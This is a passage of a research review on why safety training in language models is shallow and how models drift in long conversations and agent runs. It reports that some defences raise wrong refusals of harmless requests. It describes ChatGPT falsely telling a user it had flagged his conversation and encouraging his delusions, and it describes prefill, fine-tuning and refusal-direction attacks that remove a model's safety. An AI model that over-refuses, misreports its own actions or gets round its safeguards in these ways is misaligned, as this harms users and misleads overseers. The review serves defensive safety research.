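The proof starts from the way a network turns scores into probabilities. When one token already has almost all the probability, small changes to the scores barely alter the result. If $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores, the gradient of the probabilities at every late position is smaller than

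$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

Late tokens therefore add little to the training gradient, and each update mainly changes the opening. The late predictions become slightly less certain but remain nearly certain, so the same reasoning applies to the next update. Over many updates, the trained model's late predictions stay close to the base model's. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response to another.

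In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns little from tokens it already predicts with high probability. The loss gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. That magnitude is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99.

The assumption holds only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, so the average push was about half the maximum. In a hypothetical refusal with five opening tokens at probability 0.05 and 100 later tokens at 0.5, the total push would be 4.75 from the opening and 50 from the rest. The later tokens could still have less effect if their pushes partly cancel, since refusals open almost identically but then vary in wording. The theorem also assumes a cap on the total size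 of the updates, so it assumes part of its conclusion.

On this account, training on a refusal that follows a harmful passage should produce a large gradient at any point in a response, because the refusal is highly unexpected there. Examples that place the harmful passage only at the start may not teach a model to recover from one that appears later.

### Training on responses that begin badly and recover

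Qi and colleagues had already tried such examples in 2024. They put together 256 sets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the request. The other half, it first received up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and training raised the probability of refusing from that point:

$$P(r\mid x,h_1,\dots,h_k),\qquad 1\le k\le 100$$

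The resulting text breaks off mid-answer and is incoherent, which is partly why ordinary training data contain nothing like it. Meta had not made its safety training public, so the researchers applied the method to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also trained the model on ordinary requests paired with its original answers to preserve its usefulness.

When answers began with five tokens of a harmful response, the training reduced the harmful-response rate from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The KL divergence from the base model also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers. Under varied sampling settings with no fixed opening, the harmful-response rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. In a general comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

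The protection was weaker against automatically optimised inputs, where 18.4% of requests still produced harmful answers, down from 36.5%. Further fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety.

### Tests by other groups

Other groups have retested recovery training on the same model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), for example, used it as a baseline for their own method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. The table gives harmful-response rates when the response starts with harmful text.

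| Test by | Without recovery examples | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Bach and colleagues | 23.0% | 0.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30.1% | 0.2% |
| *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* | 80.4% | 9.0% |

All four found a large reduction, but their starting rates range from 23% to 80%. These rates are not directly comparable across rows because they depend on the assumed attack, the number of attempts and the judge, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. The 80.4% also comes from a model with extra training on plain refusals, not from the original model, and that training may have raised the rate. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama 2 plain refusal training, its rate rose from 30.1% to 64.5%, although the rates of three other models fell slightly.

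*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* also tested its prediction by placing harmful passages partway through refusals. It compared plain refusal training, recovery training with 50-token harmful openings, and a new version of recovery training with harmful passages at varied positions. The new version tried 32 positions for each example and chose the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully.

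| Training | 50 tokens at the start | 50 tokens partway | 100 tokens at the start | 100 tokens partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Recovery at the start | 9.0% | 22.3% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Recovery at varied positions | 11.0% | 3.4% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

With plain refusals, a harmful passage had about the same effect at the start of the response as it did later, after the response had begun to refuse. A refusal at the start therefore gives little protection if harmful text appears later. The fall from 80.4% to 22.3% suggests that most of the benefit of recovery training at the start carried over to later positions, although the paper describes the transfer as poor.

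The length of the harmful text in training also seems to matter. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to recover from 50-token harmful openings, the rate was 4.2% with openings of 50 tokens, 20.6% with 75 and 29.0% with 100. The model had learned to recover mainly from openings no longer than those in its training.

Recovery training helped less against attacks that did not supply the start of the response. Xie and colleagues tested requests disguised as programming tasks. Llama 3's harmful-response rate was 58.8% after plain refusal training and 46.7% when the training included recovery examples. Adding these examples made no difference in Gemma and raised Mistral's rate from 77.5% to 92.5%.

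### Removing the refusal direction during training

DeepRefusal, the main method of Xie and colleagues, combines recovery examples with a second kind of training, which removes the refusal direction from the network's hidden states at randomly chosen layers and tokens. The model must still refuse, so it has to learn ways of refusing that don't depend on that one direction. In the version they preferred, each layer had a 50% chance of being selected, as did each token within a selected layer, so any one hidden state lost the direction about a quarter of the time.

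Their results for Llama 3 8B separate the effects of the two parts. The table gives harmful-response rates.

| Training | Response starts with harmful text | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal of the direction | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each type of training protected the model against the disturbance used in that training, but hardly at all against the other. A model that recovers well from a harmful opening may therefore still rely on a single internal direction to do so, and one with a more robust internal mechanism may still fail to recover from such an opening.

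Results were less consistent in other models. With the direction removed, Llama 2 still answered 36.9% of requests harmfully, and Mistral answered 73.5% of the disguised programming requests. The combined training also lowered Llama 3's conversation quality score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, while plain refusal training lowered it to 6.27.

### Safety checks throughout pretraining

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, start much earlier, in pretraining. They split pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one safe or unsafe. They inserted each label after its segment and added a signal to stop when the label was unsafe. A model trained on this text learns to judge what it has just written as it generates text. Fine-tuning then uses the same format, with a judgement of the request at the start of every response.

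The first test of the idea used an artificial world of invented facts about drugs and their effects. A request counted as harmful if it asked which drug would cause a given injury. Removing all text that answered such questions did not prevent harmful answers, because a model could still learn that a drug causes an injury and then reverse the fact. With a fixed opening, this filtered model gave harmful answers to 30.6% of harmful requests. A model trained on the same filtered data with safety labels did so for 7.6%. Removing every mention of an injury brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

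They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. Models with labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning resisted harmful openings better than models with labels only in fine-tuning. They recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80%, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. Comparing these two groups is fairer than comparing against an ordinary model, because the fine-tuning data also contained recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues used.

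The labels may work for much the same reason as the turn markers that researchers reinserted into responses. A model that checks itself every 100 words has many chances to stop, so a shallow tendency to refuse at each check could be enough to end the response.

The checks also have to survive later changes to the model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, they mixed in 30 of their own training examples and prompted it to begin each response with a check. The harmful-response rate was 7%. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5%, and even fine-tuning on school mathematics raised it to 20.75%. Only a company that hosts its own model can enforce such measures, as with blocking prefilling.

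### Deciding before replying

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, use the opening's influence on the rest of the response instead of spreading safety over the whole response. Their model first writes a brief assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. They trained it by reinforcement learning on conversations designed to be either harmful or harmless. In one version, the reward required only that the last decision match the type of conversation and that a reply follow it.

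On five tests of harmful conversations, this version raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3 8B. Instructing the models to use the same format, without training them, raised the shares only to 66.3% and 71.8%.

Ma and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the same model with the instructions alone. They measured it along a fixed text, the original model's ordinary reply, which contained no assessment or decision. The divergence spread across the positions where an assessment would normally come, peaked near where a decision would come and then faded, instead of peaking at the first token. This doesn't show what happens when the model writes a decision.

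Their interventions are better evidence. When they inserted a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they inserted a decision to comply, safety fell sharply in the untrained models but stayed much higher in the trained ones, so training had changed more than the decision itself.

They then added the first tokens of a harmful answer after a decision to refuse. A handful of these tokens removed most of the protection in the untrained models. In the trained Llama the protection faded gradually, while the trained Qwen did little better than its untrained version as the harmful text got longer. For Qwen at least, training seems to have moved the decisive point to a better place more than it extended safety beyond it.

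### Why KL divergence is not a measure of safety

Since 256 examples can teach a model to recover, shallow alignment depends on what developers train models to do and is not unavoidable in models that write from left to right. This fits the theorem, because recovery examples break its assumption that each response continues predictably. But the training extends safety only to a limited depth, and none of these experiments shows that recovery extends to contexts very different from those in training.

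A model can also be shallow by the KL measure and still resist harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers with a penalty that mainly kept its first five tokens close to their original probabilities. Fine-tuning raised the model's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 88.9% without the penalty, but only to 4.6% with it. The penalty would not help if someone else supplied the opening of the response.

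A model could also diverge from its base model throughout a harmful answer and still finish it, because differences in style raise the divergence too. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens their method penalised were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

### Wrong refusals

A model can also lower its harmful-response rate by refusing more requests of all kinds. The general tests in several of these papers would probably miss this, since questions about mathematics or everyday tasks rarely look dangerous. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would be a better test for it.

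Xie and colleagues found that Llama 3 wrongly refused 39.5% of such requests after plain refusal training and 20.0% after recovery training. When they added random removal of the refusal direction to the training, the rate rose to 28.5% in their preferred version and to 49.5% in the version that removed it everywhere. Recovery examples therefore don't necessarily make a model more cautious overall, but training it to refuse with the refusal direction removed everywhere can.

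Wrong refusals increased more in the decision-first models. On the harder of two tests, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen. Some of these models' safety gain may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare the methods at settings that produce the same rate of wrong refusals.

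## Long conversations and long-running agents

The training experiments mostly tested a single response to a single request. Over a long conversation or task, a model may gradually depart from its instructions, which researchers call drift. Most of the controlled evidence on drift comes from conversations in which another model plays the user. The evidence from real use consists of company statements and individual cases.

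### Instruction drift between two chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. Each copy had its own opening instructions, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful. The researchers wrote 100 such instructions, each with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with the test question and generated a new reply. They left the test replies out of the conversation, so the replies could not affect later rounds.

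Across 200 conversations with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the average score fell significantly within the eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instructions, although it had seen only the messages the partner wrote under them. Those messages may have worked like examples in a many-shot context. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had no instructions, and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the drift.

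The result shows that a model can stop following its instructions during a conversation even when nobody is trying to make it do so. It doesn't measure safety, because most of the instructions concerned style, format or simple facts.

### Attention to the opening instructions

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured how much attention the network paid to the opening instructions. If the instructions are the first $s$ tokens of the context, their share of the attention when the model writes token $t$ is

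$$\pi(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{s}a_{tj}$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the weight on token $j$. If the network spread its attention evenly, the share would be $s/t$, which falls smoothly as the context grows, whoever wrote the text in between.

In one attention head of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the measured share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, when the partner's text entered the context. Simple dilution would also have lowered the share as the model added its own text.

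Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In a simplified network, the internal vectors of tokens the model writes stay within roughly the same narrow cone as those of its instructions. Vectors from someone else's text can point in new directions and widen the cone, so the instructions make up a smaller share of it. The argument for widening assumes that the vectors of the user's tokens point in random directions, which isn't true of real messages.

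These measurements show only that attention and obedience fall together, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The topic, the context length and the number of messages from the partner all change over the same rounds, and any of them could be responsible. The attention figures also come from a smaller model than the drift scores do.

They also replaced the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scaled down the attention to everything else to compensate. With $k=0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20% and a share of 64% becomes 80%, so the boost is proportionally largest where attention has fallen most. The models followed their instructions better but scored lower on a general knowledge test. For the same drop in score, the method improved instruction-following at least as much as repeating the instructions before the user's messages.

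Attention to the instructions therefore affects whether a model follows them. But extra attention would probably help even if the drift had another cause, such as the growing number of messages in the partner's style. The intervention also worked best early in the conversation, while repeating the instructions worked better later. One would expect the opposite if fading attention were the main problem. A more direct test would hold the share of attention on the instructions at its first-round value and check whether the drift disappears.

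*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor performance in long conversations to a combination of dilution, early errors that carry over into later turns, and a shift of focus towards recent content. Its system stores standing instructions separately, always places them first, compresses the model's old replies and drops irrelevant turns. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the system scored on average about one point out of ten higher than strong alternatives. Because it makes all these changes at once, the gain doesn't show which of the three problems matters most.

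### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They measured drift at each turn as the KL divergence between the predictions of a test model and those of GPT-4.1 for the same conversation. The test models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2 (7 billion). In one task, a model rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, it played a customer with a set goal in a simulated shop or airline booking service.

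The divergence went up and down but did not climb steadily. To estimate where it would settle, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to its changes:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, divergence tends to fall after high values, and the average change is zero at $D^*=-a/b$. $D^*$ was 20.4 for the smaller Llama model and 14.8 for the larger one.

A negative slope is weak evidence that something pulls the model back. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random number around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and $b$ would be −1. The fitted slope for the larger Llama was −1.05. Eight turns also provide only seven changes, and in a series that short even a random walk would tend to produce a negative slope. The results are consistent with a divergence that stays roughly level for eight turns, but we can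 infer little from them about turn 50. The measure would also miss any drift that the test model shared with GPT-4.1.

Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders of the original goal. In the customer simulations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The effect on the estimated stable levels is less clear than the paper suggests. The level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The smaller model's fit with reminders also has a slope of −2.44, which implies no stable level, because each departure from 17.6 would lead to one 1.44 times as large in the other direction.

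### Reminders over 28 messages

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,200 longer conversations of 28 messages each. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated the symptoms visible in those messages on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The table's last column gives the reduction in the rate of decline after message 8, when reminders could first take effect.

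| Reminder | Score after 4 messages | Score after 28 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, when drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored to the drift detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

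Without reminders, the score fell by about 8 points between messages 4 and 8, and then by about 2.4 points every four messages through the end. Leins and colleagues don't think this directly contradicts the stable-level claim, because the two studies measured different things. A customer's conversation with a shop also keeps returning to the customer's goal, whereas the friend never mentioned the student's assigned character.

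Sending reminders only after drift was detected had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. Some drift had already occurred by then, and the monitor triggered reminders at least as often as the schedule did. The tailored reminders were much more effective. For these, a separate model described which behaviours had become too weak or too strong. Their success may be partly due to the test itself, because the ratings that shaped the reminders used the same scale as the final score.

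Some of the decline may also be natural, because a student who has already described trouble concentrating need not show it in every group of four messages. The models also drifted away from an unusual assigned character, probably towards their default manner. Such drift could make a model safer if the assigned character were harmful.

### The Assistant Axis

Drift away from the default character is more worrying for safety. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured it inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they took the average hidden state as the ordinary Assistant and subtracted the average over hundreds of roles, from consultant to ghost. This gave a direction $v$, found much like the refusal direction. A higher $h\cdot v$ means a more Assistant-like hidden state $h$.

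They then had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models did this with all three simulated users. Conversations on every subject had the same turn limit, so the number of turns alone cannot explain the difference.

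Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position along the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If they are right, some of what looks like decay is a reaction to messages that are becoming more emotional or more probing. Decay is hard to separate from this reaction because each message also grows out of the conversation so far.

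One example suggests drift can reverse. At the start of a conversation, Qwen played a broker in illegal financial information and gave unethical answers. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to the Assistant's normal range, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety by giving a model a role in one turn and asking a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

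They also tested an intervention that keeps a hidden state from falling below a chosen value $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h'=h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

The formula raises $h\cdot v$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise changes nothing. In tests that combined a harmful role with a harmful question, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

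Lu and colleagues also replayed several simulated conversations with and without the limit. They kept the user messages identical, so only the change inside the network can account for the differences in the replies. Without the limit, Qwen endorsed a user's growing delusions about AI consciousness, and Llama encouraged a distressed user's withdrawal from other people and failed to recognise an emergency. With it, both models answered more cautiously and suggested contact with others. However, the conversations were chosen as examples, and the simulated users may not write like real people in distress.

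When Lu and colleagues pushed the models towards the Assistant end of the axis, harmful responses became much rarer but refusals increased only slightly. The models mostly engaged with the question and steered it towards a harmless answer, so the safer behaviour did not rely on opening with a stock refusal. This is some evidence that safe behaviour need not depend on the first tokens of a response.

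### Attractors in conversations between models

If drift does level off, the level may depend on the model and its partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and tracked how the lists changed. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a region characteristic of that model, whatever the subject. The researchers call such regions attractors.

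When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the other's region, but some moved further than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have with its own copy and 1 means it ended where its partner would have, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do. A user with a strong style might pull a model in a similar way, although the study included no human users.

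In discussions without assigned sides, each model's stance levelled off at its own point on the scale rather than becoming steadily more extreme. A stable end state may still be undesirable. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 repeatedly moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

### Product limits and company statements

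In February 2023, soon after reporting problems in Bing chats of 15 or more questions, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and it cleared the context at the end of each session. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft had already suggested two causes. In a long session, the model could fail to identify which question it was answering. It also sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions, which Microsoft said took a lot of prompting. Only the first cause is about length, but a cap on turns would reduce both problems, so a successful cap would not show which one was responsible.

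Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. By March 8 the limits were ten and 120, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) quotes a Microsoft executive who attributed the increase to steady progress on quality.

In its August 2025 statement on ChatGPT, OpenAI attributed more of the problem to the model, writing that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT also has separate classifiers that block unsafe responses, and OpenAI acknowledged that these sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A harmful answer late in a conversation could therefore reflect failures in both the model and the classifiers. OpenAI gave no figures for how often either failure occurred.

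Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

OpenAI's tests from May 2026 suggest that the problem persisted. OpenAI reported that after a further update, safe responses in long conversations rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A rate can rise by half only if it starts at two thirds or less, so before the update the model must have failed to respond safely in at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests. These tests were deliberately difficult and probably differed from the earlier ones, so this doesn't contradict the 95% figure.

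The May 2026 tests measure whether a model can connect a late request with earlier warning signs, whereas OpenAI's 2025 statement described a model that responds well at first and badly later. A model could fail the newer tests even if its safety training held up throughout, because it treated each message in isolation. OpenAI now also carries some context between chats by having a separate model write short factual notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations rose by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

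### A million-word conversation

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined more than a million words of Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts with his permission. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and it urged him to contact government agencies.

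When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation and people would review it, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and later sent general advice about errors in ChatGPT's answers. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

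The million words are probably not the cause, because ChatGPT could not have had them all in its context. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the transcripts come to some 1.3 million tokens, more than three times the context window of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. ChatGPT must have produced its late replies from a fraction of the exchange, perhaps with some stored notes about the user.

The false promises may have had nothing to do with length either. A chatbot might claim in its first reply that it can alert its developer. One could test this by putting the same request to the same model in a fresh chat and comparing the answers.

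### What cases from use can and cannot show

The Bing sessions and Brooks's transcripts show that models degenerate in ordinary use, without any researcher trying to cause it. They can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. But they don't show how often models degenerate, because people are much more likely to publish long conversations that went badly than ones that went well.

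Harmful replies in very long conversations are poor evidence that length causes harm, because people who have very long conversations differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of chats with people in distress and in 0.01% of other chats, whatever their length. If people in distress account for 1% of short chats and 30% of long ones, harmful replies will occur in about 0.02% of short chats and 0.31% of long ones, a 15-fold difference even though length has no effect.

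Long chats also contain more replies. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a chat with 10 replies has a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a chat with 300 replies has a 26% chance. A higher risk per chat is therefore evidence of drift only if the risk per reply also rises.

With users' consent, a company with access to real conversations could separate some of these causes. It could run the model on the last message of a long chat with the full history, with only the most recent turns, and with no history, then compare the replies. The user and the final message would stay the same. Some messages would make no sense without the earlier conversation, but many requests for information would still be clear. The results would be more informative than a published transcript or a general statement that long chats are less reliable.

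### Agents that lose track of their instructions

In an agent's context, most of the text after the opening instructions comes from tools and the agent itself. In 2026, while testing a model that can work alone for very long periods, OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs. Training a model to retain instructions kept it aligned for longer.

This is closer to causal evidence than the attention measurements in chatbots, since OpenAI changed the models' ability to remember instructions and their behaviour changed. However, OpenAI published no figures, and the training may also have taught the model to give instructions more weight in general. Poor memory wasn't the only problem either. The model kept trying where earlier ones would have given up, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and a model could work around an instruction even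 if it remembered it perfectly.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect, because each step may look acceptable even when the sequence does not. Such a failure may involve no refusal, so the first tokens of a response do little to explain it.

Shortening an agent's context can make it more likely to get stuck in a loop of repeated actions. *DeLoop* (2026) measured how often this happened to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 300 programming-based tasks, comparing an agent that kept its full history with agents whose older history was summarised or cut.

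| History available to the agent | Tasks with a loop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Standard running summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Four other kinds of summary | 50.0–52.0% | 25.0–27.0% |
| Older history cut | 65.3% | 18.0% |

Removing old text made loops about twice as common, which suggests that self-reinforcing repetition is not their only cause. The likely reason is that an agent with no record of a failed attempt will often repeat it. Clearing the context, as Microsoft did with Bing, can stop a chat from getting worse, but an agent partway through a task may lose information it needs.

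The agents in *DeLoop* used about 24,000 tokens per task with their full history, far less than a run lasting days would use. The full history of such a run may not fit in the context window, and the agent will then have to work from a summary. Whether it keeps to its instructions will depend partly on whether the summary includes them.
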